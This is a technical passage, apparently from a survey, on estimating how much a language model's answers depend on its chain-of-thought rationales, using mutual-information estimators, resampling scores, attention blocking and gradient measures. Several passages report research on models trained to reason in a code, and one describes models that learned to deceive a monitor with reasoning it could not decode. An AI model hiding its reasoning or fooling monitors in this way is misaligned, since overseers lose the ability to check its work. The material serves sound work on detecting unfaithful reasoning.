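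The method assumes that probability is roughly even within each neighbourhood, so the neighbourhoods must be small and the sample dense. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, give a simple estimate of the sample size needed. If the range of each coordinate is m times as wide as the finest feature of the distribution, the number of samples must be much larger than m to the power of the number of dimensions. With m = 10 and ten dimensions, it must be much larger than ten billion. They note that many traditional methods break down beyond about ten dimensions, counting the dimensions of both variables together, whereas text embeddings commonly have hundreds.

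The error is usually an underestimate. *MIST* (2025) reports that KSG underestimated mutual information in all its tests with medium or high dimension. The paper's own estimator, a neural network trained on many datasets with known mutual information, was nearly unbiased in the same tests, except that it overestimated when the dimension was high and the samples were few.

The length of the vectors may matter less than the complexity of the dependence between them. Using neural estimators, Abdelaleem and colleagues obtained reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples of 500-dimensional data whose dependence ran through a small number of hidden variables. They also recommend repeating the estimate on smaller subsets of the data, and their procedure flags an estimate as unreliable if it keeps drifting as the subsets grow. The link between a rationale and a letter may well be simple enough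 for this to work, but an evaluator would have to run the check to find out.

### Critics and rare events

Neural estimators usually train a critic, a function f(z,a) that should give high scores to rationales and answers that belong together. Many of them rest on the Donsker-Varadhan bound, which holds for any bounded critic:

I(Z;A) ≥ average of f over real pairs − ln(average of e^f over shuffled pairs).

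The two sides are equal when f is the logarithm of p(z,a)/(p(z)p(a)), the ratio of how often a pair occurs to how often it would occur by chance. Mutual information neural estimation (MINE) trains a neural network to maximize the right-hand side.

The second average is hard to estimate from samples. If a model picks one of e²⁰ (about 485 million) equally likely programs and its rationale spells the program out in full, the true mutual information is 20 nats. A critic might score F when the rationale matches the program and 0 otherwise, so the first average is F. Shuffled pairs match only once in 485 million cases, but each match contributes e^F to the second average, which keeps the exact bound from exceeding 20. A sample of 10,000 shuffled pairs will almost certainly contain no match. The second term is then estimated as ln 1 = 0, so the estimate of the bound is F, which training can increase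 without limit.

McAllester and Stratos (2020) generalize the point in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. An event with probability 1/N is missing from a sample of size N at least a quarter of the time. A cautious evaluator therefore has to allow for an unseen event that would add e^F/N to the second average, which limits the estimate to at most F − ln(e^F/N) = ln N. The original MINE paper included a theorem that the required sample grows only polynomially, but McAllester and Stratos found that its proof mistakenly applied an inequality for bounded variables to the exponential of such a variable. The corrected requirement is exponential.

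MINE can err in either direction. The logarithm of a sample average tends to be too low, and since the formula subtracts it, the estimate tends to be too high. But if training does not find a good critic, the estimate is too low. A variant called SMILE limits how large e^f can get, but Abdelaleem and colleagues found that it still tends to overestimate when the mutual information is high.

Rare events are also a problem for oversight, whichever estimator one uses. In the earlier example, a model wrote an unusual rationale once in 10,000 runs on average and always followed it with a harmful answer. About 37% of logs with 10,000 runs would not contain that rationale.

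InfoNCE avoids the instability by turning estimation into a matching test. It takes a batch of K pairs and checks how well the critic picks out each rationale's own answer from the K answers in the batch. Its estimate is the average over the batch of

ln [ e^f(zᵢ,aᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^f(zᵢ,aⱼ)) ].

The numerator is one of the K terms in the sum, so the fraction cannot exceed K and the estimate cannot exceed ln K. With a batch size K of 128, the limit is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits, even if the true value is much higher. InfoNCE underestimates the dependence on average, as long as the evaluator tests the critic on held-out data.

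The cap is harmless for a multiple-choice question with four equally likely letters. In a large batch, about a quarter of the answers are the same letter as the correct match, so the fraction is at most about 4 and the estimate is at most about ln 4, which is the most information the letter can carry. An evaluator with access to the model's own probabilities can also use them to build a contrastive estimator without training a critic.

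### A limit on guaranteed lower bounds

One might hope for a cleverer estimator that avoids these problems. McAllester and Stratos prove that no estimator can, if it has to come with a guarantee. Let B be any rule that turns N samples into a number, and suppose that for every possible distribution, B is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for every distribution and any N of at least 50, B is at most

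2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96. For N = 10,000, this is about 23 nats. Certifying 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ samples.

The proof compares the real data source with an artificial one that has low entropy but produces samples that look the same. A simplified version follows.

1. Draw a list of M = 50N² pairs from the real source. The artificial source picks entries from this list at random.
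2. The artificial source has at most M different outputs, so its entropy is at most ln M. Mutual information never exceeds entropy, so it too is at most ln M, which equals 2 ln N + 3.9.
3. Take N samples from the artificial source. There are fewer than N²/2 pairs of samples, and each pair picks the same entry with probability 1/M, so the chance of any repeated entry is below 1%.
4. If no entry repeats, the samples are simply N independent draws from the real source, and no test can tell the difference.
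5. The guarantee has to hold for the artificial source, so B exceeds ln M there at most 1% of the time. Since the samples are nearly always indistinguishable, B can exceed ln M only slightly more often on the real source.

McAllester and Stratos construct their artificial source differently, spreading the total probability of the rare values evenly over a limited number of them. The limit on estimation is the same here, also because a sample without repeats cannot show whether the source has a few billion possible texts or vastly more.

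The theorem matters when the output is long. A program, a summary or a proof can share dozens or hundreds of nats with the rationale before it, and no one can certify that much from a log of realistic size without assumptions about the distribution. The theorem makes no difference for a four-option answer, which holds at most 1.39 nats, because the limit is almost 13 nats even with 50 samples. Estimating the dependence may still be difficult in that case for other reasons.

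When a model writes a long output like a program, evaluators can often record just one property of it, for example whether it passes a hidden test or which of four algorithms it uses. By the data-processing inequality, the rationale gives at most as much information about this property as it gives about the whole program. A lower bound on the information about the property is therefore also a lower bound on the information about the program.

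Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, suggest replacing the KL divergence in mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The resulting measure has better statistical properties, but it requires choosing a distance between texts and is no longer in bits. Two rationales that differ by a single "not" would be close under many distances, even if they lead to opposite answers.

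### Subtracting two entropies

McAllester and Stratos propose giving up the guarantee. Mutual information is H(A) − H(A|Z), and one can estimate each entropy by training a model to predict the answer, once without the rationale and once with it. A model q's cross-entropy, estimated by averaging −ln q(a) over test data, is at least as high as the true entropy and equals it when the model is perfect. Cross-entropy is easy to measure. If −ln q(a) never exceeds 10 nats, 10,000 samples are enough to estimate the cross-entropy to within about 0.14 nats with 95% confidence.

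The difference between two overestimates can be wrong in either direction. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, write out the error for the same kind of estimator. In the notation used here, the estimate equals

I(Z;A) + D(p(A)‖q(A)) − D(p(A|Z)‖q(A|Z)),

where the last divergence is an average over rationales. If the model without the rationale is poor, the estimate is too high. If the model with the rationale is poor, the estimate is too low. The estimator therefore gives neither a lower nor an upper bound.

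McAllester and Stratos compared the estimators on correlated Gaussian variables with 128 dimensions, where the true value is known. Each estimator had 3,000 training steps with 128 fresh samples per step. All figures are in nats:

| True value | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

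These estimates are best cases, because each estimator's settings were tuned to bring its estimate as close as possible to the true value. The difference of entropies also had the advantage of using Gaussian models for Gaussian data, although it did about as well with a logistic model, which has the wrong shape for that data.

In tests on text, the estimated mutual information was 120.34 bits for pairs of related news articles and 54.72 bits for sentences and their translations. For shuffled pairs, it was −2.38 and −2.64 bits. Mutual information is never negative, so these values are errors. They are negligible next to 120 bits, but larger than the 2 bits that a four-option answer can carry at most.

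Large language models make better predictors than the small networks of 2020. Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B to estimate how much information the two halves of a passage share. Predicting the second half without the first still needed special care, because language models expect text to begin at a natural starting point and the second half may begin in mid-sentence. The researchers therefore corrected the probabilities of its first two tokens using simple word statistics. They also point out that an earlier study, based on nearest neighbours and MINE, found that 50 tokens shared more information with the next 50 tokens than with the next 150, which is impossible because the 150 include the 50. Lengthening one of the texts to see whether the estimate falls is another simple check.

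The difference of entropies works better for short answers, because their entropy is easy to estimate. With four possible letters and 10,000 runs, the plug-in estimate of H(A) is on average only about 0.00015 nats too low. The only substantial bias comes from the model that predicts the answer from the rationale, and it makes the estimate of I(Z;A) too low. If the evaluator measures that model's cross-entropy on runs held out from its training, the result is a lower bound on I(Z;A), up to sampling error.

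The information that the rationale Z adds about the answer A, given the prompt X, is I(Z;A|X) = H(A|X) − H(A|X,Z). If the evaluator estimates H(A|X) with a model that predicts the answer poorly from the prompt alone, the estimate will be too high, and the excess will be attributed to the rationale. Running each prompt many times solves this, because the evaluator can then estimate H(A|X) by counting the answers instead of predicting them.

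### Tests with known answers

Tests on Gaussian data are a poor guide to how well an estimator works on text, so researchers have looked for realistic data with known mutual information. Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, paired items that share only a class. To create one bit of mutual information, they tossed a coin to choose positive or negative, then drew two different movie reviews of that kind, one for each variable. Joining ten such pairs end to end gave ten bits. They did the same for images with handwritten zeros and ones.

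The table gives the mean squared error for text, in squared bits:

| True value | MINE | InfoNCE | SMILE (tightest limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.147 | 0.162 | 0.097 |
| 6 bits | 0.625 | 2.390 | 0.305 |
| 10 bits | 2.027 | 17.757 | 0.319 |

When the true dependence was 10 bits, InfoNCE's estimate was typically off by more than 4 bits. Even at 2 bits, a typical error was 0.3 or 0.4 bits, which is a lot for a multiple-choice test. No single estimator was best on Gaussian data, images and text. The text was also easier than a real rationale would be. Lee and Rhee used embeddings of the reviews from BERT, an early language model, which they had fine-tuned to separate positive from negative reviews. The variables shared only the reviews' sentiment, and the fine-tuning had made sentiment the clearest feature of the embeddings.

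*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, July 2026) tested a wider range of estimators on synthetic data and images, but not on text. It also concluded that no estimator was best in every case. Nearest-neighbour methods were best for low-dimensional data and needed little compute. Estimators with a trained critic worked in high dimensions but failed when mutual information was high. Generative estimators, which model the data with a diffusion process that gradually adds noise, handled high mutual information better but needed many samples and tended to overestimate without them.

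Compressing the data first helped a great deal. On photographs reduced to 16 numbers each by a trained network, KSG was within 0.01 nats of the true value at every level of dependence from 0 to 2.3 nats, and MINE was within 0.02. On the same images reduced to 512 numbers, KSG did not finish in the time allowed, while MINE stayed within 0.05. On raw images of handwritten digits, MINE was off by 0.24 to 0.40 nats whenever there was any dependence.

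How the data are represented can also affect the estimate. Rescaling each variable separately and reversibly does not change mutual information. But when the researchers turned Gaussian variables into uniform ones in this way, a generative estimator that had recovered about 100 of 128 nats recovered only about 50.

Text consists of discrete tokens, and most of these estimators were designed for continuous numbers. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi, 2026) describes INFO-SEDD, an estimator that works on tokens directly. It hides tokens at random and trains a model to restore them. Roughly, it then compares how the model restores one text when the other is visible and when the other is completely hidden, and adds up the differences over all proportions of hidden tokens. The same model handles both cases.

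They tested it on synthetic sequences of discrete symbols, with 100,000 samples and batches of 1,024. These are averages over ten runs, in nats:

| True value | INFO-SEDD | MINE | SMILE | MINDE (continuous diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.92 | 10.21 | 12.83 | 14.01 |
| 20 | 20.02 | 8.82 | 23.11 | 26.98 |
| 30 | 29.83 | 7.41 | 21.79 | 31.08 |
| 40 | 39.11 | 6.91 | 20.13 | 33.97 |
| 50 | 47.77 | 7.21 | 18.97 | 32.60 |

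MINE's estimates had a standard deviation of 6.33 over the ten runs, so any single run could have been far off, even though the figure of 10.21 looks accurate. At true values of 30 nats and above, its estimates stayed near 6.9, the logarithm of the batch size.

Real text has no known true value to compare with, so the estimators were tested with a graded form of the shuffling check. A growing share of the machine-written summaries of news articles was replaced with summaries of other articles. The mutual information should fall roughly in a straight line as this share grows, and INFO-SEDD followed that line more closely than the other estimators. This shows that its estimates respond properly to shuffling, but not that their absolute level is right, since an estimator that always gave half the true value would also produce a straight line.

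A test on DNA is closer to the case of a long rationale and a short answer. It used 100,000 sequences, each from a human or a worm, and measured how much information a sequence gives about its species, a one-bit label. The version of INFO-SEDD that models only the label, given the sequence, closely matched a reference value computed from a classifier's accuracy. The version that also had to model the DNA did worse. Likewise, an evaluator of multiple-choice answers needs to model only how well rationales predict the letter, not how they are written.

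### What an embedding can lose

Most of these methods need an embedding of the rationale, which, by the data-processing inequality, can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. Embeddings usually place texts on similar topics close together, so two solutions to the same arithmetic problem that differ in one digit may have almost identical vectors but lead to different answers. The vectors may still differ in later decimal places, so in principle no information is lost, but an estimator that relies on distances and a few thousand samples will miss the difference.

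Compressing the rationale and the answer separately carries a similar risk. Abdelaleem and colleagues note that it can miss the signal the two share. Compression keeps whatever varies most across the rationales or across the answers, such as subject or length, and the few words that decide the answer may account for very little of that variation.

Compressing the prompt is more dangerous because it can raise the conditional score. In the bypass model, the rationale and the answer both copy the same bit from the prompt, so I(Z;A|X) is zero. If an embedding of the prompt loses that bit, the rationale appears to supply it, and the estimated score is one bit. An evaluator who wants a conservative result can embed the rationale but should condition on the exact prompt.

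### Choosing an estimator

The choice depends mainly on how long the answer is and how many runs the evaluator can afford:

| Answer | Runs | Reasonable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | Hundreds | Count with about ten clusters, and shuffle | Clusters miss what decides the answer |
| Option letter | Thousands or more | Predict the letter from the rationale, and test on new runs | Weak predictor, so the score is too low |
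| Long output | Hundreds | Reduce the output to a short property, then proceed as for a letter | Dependence in the rest of the output goes unnoticed |
| Long output | Thousands or more | Difference of entropies or discrete diffusion, and shuffle | Error in either direction, with no guarantee |

With 500 runs, ten clusters and four letters, the counting bias is about 0.03 nats, small enough to correct. For long outputs, anyone who needs a guaranteed lower bound should use the short property, even with a large budget. An estimate without a guarantee may be enough if the goal is only to compare two models.

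To estimate I(Z;A|X), the evaluator also has to decide how many prompts to use and how many times to run each. Ten thousand prompts with one run each give no direct evidence of how the answer varies for a fixed prompt. With 100 prompts and 100 runs each, counting the answer letters underestimates H(A|X) by at most about 0.015 nats. A predictor that reads both the prompt and the rationale can then estimate H(A|X,Z), but its estimate will be too high. Both errors lower the estimate of I(Z;A|X), so a clearly positive result on new runs is good evidence of dependence for those 100 prompts, though not necessarily for others.

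## Computing the dependence from the model's own probabilities

The estimators in the previous section use a log of the model's runs. An evaluator who can run the model can instead directly compute p(a|x,z), the probability of answer a given prompt x and rationale z. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the evaluator can input the prompt, rationale and answer, then multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This gives the exact value in a single pass. Only p(a|x), the probability of the answer averaged over all the rationales the model might have written for that prompt, still requires sampling.

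### The resampling score

Anwar and colleagues estimate this average from a small group of rationales. For one prompt x, the procedure is:

1. Have the model write K rationales, z₁ to z_K, with an answer after each.
2. Compute the probability of each answer aᵢ after every rationale in the group, including its own.
3. Take the log of the answer's probability under its own rationale, and subtract the log of the average over the group.

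The score of run i is therefore

sᵢ = ln p(aᵢ|x,zᵢ) − ln [ (1/K) Σₖ p(aᵢ|x,zₖ) ].

Each group has K = 16 rationales. Suppose an answer has probability 0.9 under its own rationale and 0.3 under each of the other fifteen. The average is (0.9 + 15 × 0.3) / 16 = 0.3375, and the score is ln(0.9/0.3375) = 0.98 nats. If the answer has probability 0.9 under all sixteen, the score is zero, because the model would give that answer equally often after any of them.

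| Probability under own rationale | Under each of the other fifteen | Score | Score if the average leaves out the own rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.06 | −1.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.77 | Infinite |

A single score is negative when the model gives an answer that its own rationale made less likely than the other rationales did, as in the third row. The evaluator averages the scores over the group and then over prompts.

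For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can read off the probabilities of the four letters after each rationale instead of sampling answers, then compute the average KL divergence between each of these distributions and their mean. The result has the same expected value as the estimate from sampled answers, with less noise.

Scoring one run's answer after another run's rationale is a small intervention that directly tests whether swapping rationales changes the answer probabilities. The model wrote each pasted rationale for the same prompt.

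### Why the score errs low

The expected score is the average entropy of the mixture of answer distributions from K rationales, minus H(A|X,Z). The true value, I(Z;A|X), is H(A|X) − H(A|X,Z), where H(A|X) is the entropy of the mixture over every rationale the model could write. Sixteen rationales are on average less varied than the full range, so the entropy of their mixture and the score are both too low on average. Counting clusters biases the score in the opposite direction.

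The shortfall is small for short answers. If half of a model's rationales make it answer B and the other half make it answer C, the true value is ln 2 = 0.69 nats, and the expected score with K = 16 is about 0.66. With four equally likely letters, the shortfall is about 0.1 nats.

Anwar and colleagues derive the lower bound by showing that their score is InfoNCE with the model's own log-probability in place of a trained critic. Like InfoNCE, the score cannot exceed ln K, or 2.77 nats for K = 16, because the average includes the answer's own rationale. They also say that the variance falls in proportion to 1/K. This is plausible for the average over a group, but a single run's score will always vary with the answer the model happened to give.

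Leaving the answer's own rationale out of the average gives an upper bound instead. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) shows this for any case where the conditional probability is known. In the first row of the table, the lower estimate is 0.98 nats and the upper is 1.10. The two bracket the true value only on average over many runs, and a single answer that is nearly impossible under the other rationales can make the upper estimate very large. Computing both takes almost no extra computation, and a wide gap between them is a sign that K is too small.

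### Long answers and division by length

The score quickly approaches its maximum as outputs get longer. Suppose a program has 200 tokens, and swapping its rationale for another lowers the probability of each token by 5%. The probability of the whole program falls by a factor of about 28,000, so the other fifteen rationales contribute almost nothing to the average. The score is then practically ln 16, about the same as if the rationale had determined every line.

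Anwar and colleagues divide each score by the number of tokens in the output. They also use the score as a training reward, which could favour needlessly long outputs without the division. The result is in nats per token and no longer estimates I(Z;A|X). The ceiling becomes 2.77/200 = 0.014 for a program of 200 tokens and 0.028 for one of 100, so among runs that have reached the ceiling, the normalised score reflects only length. Stock phrases also lower the normalised score, because they are equally predictable from every rationale and so add tokens without adding to the original score.

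Normalised scores are therefore hard to interpret alone. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, on difficult science questions with a reward for correct answers. Its normalised score averaged 0.039, which could mean that its rationales mattered little, that it gave the same answer in most runs, or that its outputs contained many predictable tokens.

### Blocking attention

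Jia and colleagues compute scores from one rationale at a time, with at least one for each of their three properties. For sufficiency they use H_q(A|Z), the entropy of the answer according to a separate model q that reads the rationale. They use a separate model because the question is whether the text would inform an outside observer. But an entropy computed only from q's probabilities is low whenever q is confident, even if q expects a different answer from the one the model gave. Scoring the actual answer avoids this. *CASE* (2026) uses such a bound, which holds for any predictor r that reads the rationale:

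I(Z;A) ≥ H(A) + average of ln r(a|z).

For the other two properties, Jia and colleagues intervene inside the model. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one, and an evaluator can block it between chosen parts of the text. Blocking attention from the answer to the prompt yields a distribution that they write as p(A|Z), and blocking attention from the answer to the rationale yields p(A|X). They compare each with the ordinary distribution:

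Direct effect = D( p(A|X,Z) ‖ p(A|Z) )

Necessity = D( p(A|X,Z) ‖ p(A|X) ).

A complete rationale should have a low direct effect, and a necessary one should have a high necessity score. Suppose that a hint leads a model to choose "open" over "closed" with probability 0.95. Blocking the prompt lowers the probability of "open" to 0.2, which gives a direct effect of 1.34 nats. Blocking the rationale instead lowers it only to 0.9, which gives a necessity score of 0.02 nats. We would expect these scores if the hint bypassed the reasoning.

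Blocking also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, where each answer token could draw on everything before it. Attention weights always add up to one, so the weight that normally goes to the blocked text moves to other tokens. This shift may change the answer, whatever information the blocked text contained. In a multiple-choice test, blocking the prompt also hides the list of options. A rationale may correctly conclude that the path must be closed, but the model no longer has access to the list that shows "closed" is option C. The direct effect will then be high even though the reasoning was complete.

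A second problem is that the direct effect could be low even when the model takes a shortcut. If the mask blocks only the path from the answer to the prompt, the model still reads the prompt while it processes the rationale, and its hidden states at those positions can carry the hint to the answer even if the text never mentions it. *CASE* allows for this in one of its propositions by counting hidden states, along with the tokens, as part of what the rationale passes to the answer. To learn what the text alone conveys, an evaluator has to give it to a model that has not seen the prompt.

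KL divergences can also become very large when the model is nearly certain. If it gives an answer with probability 1, the divergence is −ln of that answer's probability after blocking, which is 0.7 nats for a probability of 0.5 and 6.9 nats for 0.001. A few extreme cases can therefore dominate the average. In a model that Jia and colleagues had trained to repair code, the direct effect rose and fell with the model's certainty, so it did not measure the shortcut alone.

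### Gradient shares

For this reason, Jia and colleagues rely mainly on gradients. The model represents each token t as a vector eₜ, and the gradient shows how much a tiny change in that vector would affect the answer's loss, L = −ln p(a|x,z). With gₜ = ‖∂L/∂eₜ‖ for the size of the gradient, they define

Prompt share = Σ gₜ over the prompt / Σ gₜ over prompt, rationale and answer

Rationale share = Σ gₜ over the rationale / Σ gₜ over prompt, rationale and answer.

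A low prompt share represents completeness, and a high rationale share represents necessity. The prompt share varied much more smoothly with certainty than the KL measure did. One likely reason is that when there are two possible answers, every gradient contains the same factor, 1 − p(a|x,z), which cancels in the division.

When the answer is a single token, its own vector has no effect on its probability, so the two shares add up to 1 and amount to one piece of evidence. The shares also depend on length. If every token has the same gradient, a prompt of 100 tokens and a rationale of 900 give a rationale share of 0.9, so a model can score higher just by writing more. Gradients also describe only the effect of tiny changes to vectors, which don't correspond to any actual edit of the text. Jia and colleagues therefore call their measures diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

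| Score | Property | Better | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling score | Dependence given the prompt, I(Z;A\|X) | High | Sampling, and answer probabilities after a pasted rationale |
| Entropy under a reader, H_q(A\|Z) | Sufficiency | Low | The rationale's text and any open model |
| KL with the prompt blocked | Completeness | Low | Control of attention, usually through the weights |
| KL with the rationale blocked | Necessity | High | Control of attention, usually through the weights |
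| Prompt share of the gradient | Completeness | Low | Weights |
| Rationale share of the gradient | Necessity | High | Weights |

Blocking attention also takes a lot of computing resources for long texts. The masks Jia and colleagues used in training were incompatible with a fast attention method, and the resources needed grew with the square of the text's length. The researchers left the masks out of their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model.

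### Removing or replacing the rationale

Simpler scores compare the answer's probability before and after a change to the text. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, write p₀ for the probability with the original rationale and p₁ for the probability after the change, and compute

(ln p₀ − ln p₁) / −(ln p₀ + ln p₁),

which lies between −1 and 1. For their necessity score, they remove the rationale and instruct the model not to reason. For "substantivity", they replace the rationale with reasoning of the same length about an unrelated task. A third score uses a paraphrase and reverses the sign, so that it is negative if the model depends on the exact wording.

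Removal measures something different from resampling. One of the tasks tested is to find how many swaps make a string of zeros and ones alternate. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, solved 18% of these problems without reasoning and 100% with it. A model that is right every time gives the same answer after each of sixteen rationales, so its resampling score is near zero. Its removal score would be high, because it can rarely solve the problem without a rationale. An evaluator who gets a resampling score near zero should therefore also try removal before deciding that the rationale did nothing.

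Liu and colleagues tested their scores on versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think that they had trained to have known faults. The necessity score identified a model that had been given the correct answer in its prompt, the substantivity score identified one that wrote about an unrelated problem while solving the real one, and the paraphrase score identified one that reasoned in a code. The first is an easy case because the model could copy the answer from its prompt. A model that silently settles on its own answer may be harder to detect.

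Their formula also exaggerates small changes when the model is almost certain. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.3 scores 0.84, and a fall from 0.99 to 0.9 scores 0.83, although the second would rarely change the answer. As with blocked attention, an unfamiliar input can lower the probability by itself. Liu and colleagues warn that scores may be inflated for models trained to follow a particular reasoning format, and they compare each altered model with its own starting point instead of with other models.

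Other scores divide the credit among the steps of a rationale. *LIFT* (2025) replaces one step with a counterfactual statement, using a collection of arithmetic equations and facts from Wikidata, and measures the drop in the answer's log-probability:

ln p(a|x,z) − ln p(a|x,z with step i replaced).

This can miss steps that repeat each other, for the reason Janzing and colleagues gave about redundant wires.

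*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) tracks the model's uncertainty as the rationale grows. The gain from step k is H(A|X,Z up to step k−1) − H(A|X,Z up to step k), with each entropy averaged over the tokens of the reference answer. Here A is the correct answer, not the one the model gave, so the score concerns how useful the reasoning is for solving the problem. Entropy also falls when a step makes the model confident in something wrong.

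*Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) proves that the information a step gives about the answer, once the other steps are known, is at most the entropy of that step given the steps before it. If a model would write "12 × 7 = 84" in 99% of runs and one particular alternative in the rest, this limit is 0.056 nats. The model may still rely heavily on the step. As in the relay model, the answer may copy the 84 every time, so changing it to 85 could change every answer.

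### Whose probabilities, and at what temperature

Anwar and colleagues score answers with the probabilities of the model that wrote them. The score counts everything the model can get from its rationale, including information that no one else can read. In one experiment, small Qwen models learned to solve equations while making a monitor believe that they would fail. One run, which was also rewarded for a high resampling score, developed reasoning that the monitor could not decode. That run had by far the highest score, although it solved few equations.

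They suggest that scoring with another model, such as the monitor, would penalise such reasoning. InfoNCE underestimates the dependence on average whatever critic it uses, so another model's probabilities also give a lower bound on I(Z;A|X). A high score from another model is therefore evidence that the original model's answers depend on its rationales and that others can read the relevant part. A low score may only mean that the scoring model was weak. The version that leaves out the answer's own rationale gives an upper bound only when it uses the original model's probabilities.

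Those probabilities must also be the ones the model samples from, which depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.01 at temperature 0.5. If the model ran at 0.5 and the evaluator reads its probabilities at 1, the upper bound can fail and the lower bound may be looser than necessary. Some samplers also drop unlikely tokens, and the evaluator should drop the same tokens when scoring.

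### Different wordings and stated conclusions

The probability of an answer is the probability of one exact string of tokens. "Closed", "a closed path" and "it must be closed" are separate strings with the same meaning, and a rationale that uses one of them makes that wording more likely in the answer. Suppose half of a model's rationales always lead to the first wording and half to the second. The true dependence between rationale and answer is then ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, but all of it comes from the wording, since the model makes the same choice every time.

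The simplest way to avoid multiple wordings of the same answer is to ask the model for a single letter. If that is impossible, the evaluator can add up the probabilities of all the common wordings of each answer before taking logs. For programs, where no list of wordings would be complete, the evaluator can sample several programs after each rationale and record a property such as whether they pass a hidden test. This loses the exact probabilities and brings back some of the sampling error.

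Rationales that end by naming an option cause a different problem. As an earlier section showed, that last line can account for the whole score. Anwar and colleagues note that repeating the answer does not raise the score when the other rationales lead to the same answer, because there is then no contrast between them. The problem therefore arises when conclusions vary between runs.

To fix this, the evaluator cuts each rationale just before the model first commits to an option, treats the sentence that names the option as the answer, and computes the resampling score from the reasons before the cut. This estimates I(R;C|X), the dependence between reasons and conclusion. The cut can be hard to place in rationales that weigh several options. If the model names its choice in the first sentence, there are no reasons before the cut to score.

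### Models that hide their reasoning or probabilities

Outsiders often lack the access these scores require. According to its documentation in November 2026, OpenAI does not return the raw text of its models' reasoning, although later requests can reuse the reasoning in opaque or encrypted form. Answer probabilities may also be missing. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". A user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got them by switching reasoning off, which leaves no chain of thought to test. The newer GPT-6.2 models do not allow reasoning to be switched off.

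Anthropic does not return the raw chain of thought of its Claude models under any setting, according to its documentation page *Thinking*. Users can get a summary written by a different model, but most recent models omit it by default. When a user sends back a reasoning block whose text was omitted, the server ignores any text placed in it, so an evaluator cannot substitute another rationale this way. Several models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the visible answer.

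Jia and colleagues propose replacing the closed model's probabilities with those of an open model q, given the same prompt, rationale and answer. This works better for some properties than for others. If q can solve the problem from the prompt alone, its answer barely changes when the rationale is removed, even if the closed model relied on it. q may also rely heavily on a rationale that had no effect on the closed model's answer.

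A resampling score with an open reader allows a limited conclusion, even from summaries. An evaluator would run the closed model many times on each prompt and use q to score each answer after its own summary and after the summaries from other runs. If the summariser sees only the prompt and the hidden reasoning, a summary cannot contain more information about the answer than those two do. If answers then score higher on average after their own summaries, that is evidence that they depend on the hidden reasoning. It would not show that the summaries include the part that mattered, because a hint left out of a summary could still have decided the answer.

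## Measuring information in hidden layers: the information bottleneck dispute

An evaluator who has a model's weights can measure how much information its hidden activations carry, in addition to examining its text and output probabilities. Researchers first tried this on small neural networks, then argued for years about what they had measured. The same problem affects recent studies that measure information in a language model's hidden states while it reasons.

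### The bottleneck objective

A neural network passes its input X through a series of layers. We write T for the activations of one hidden layer, which are the numbers its neurons output, and Y for the correct label, which can differ from the network's own answer A. In 1999, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck, a method for summarising X so that the summary keeps what is relevant to Y and drops the rest. The best summary T minimises

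I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term penalizes all the information T retains about the input, and the second rewards the information T contains about the label. The number β sets the weight of the second term.

Suppose X is one of 4,096 equally likely strings of 12 bits, half of them with label 0 and half with label 1. The objective for three possible summaries, in bits, is:

| Summary T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective |
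|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the whole input | 12 | 1 | 12 − β |
| The label alone | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| The same for every input | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If β is above 1, no summary does better than the label alone. If β is below 1, it is best to keep nothing. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, gives the general solution, in which p(t|x) is proportional to

p(t) exp(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))).

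The method therefore tends to give an input x a summary t that predicts nearly the same labels as x does, and it merges inputs that predict the same labels.

In a simple network, each layer computes its activations from the previous layer alone. The data-processing inequality therefore implies that neither I(X;T) nor I(T;Y) can increase from one layer to the next. Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that the layers act as a series of bottlenecks, although the network is not trained on the bottleneck objective.

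### Fitting and compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested this idea on data like those in the example, with 12 binary inputs and a balanced binary label. Their network had layers of 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons after the input. The hidden neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat (saturates) at both ends. To estimate the information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins, replaced each activation with its bin number, and counted how often each combination occurred. They repeated this throughout training and plotted I(X;T) against I(T;Y) for every layer.

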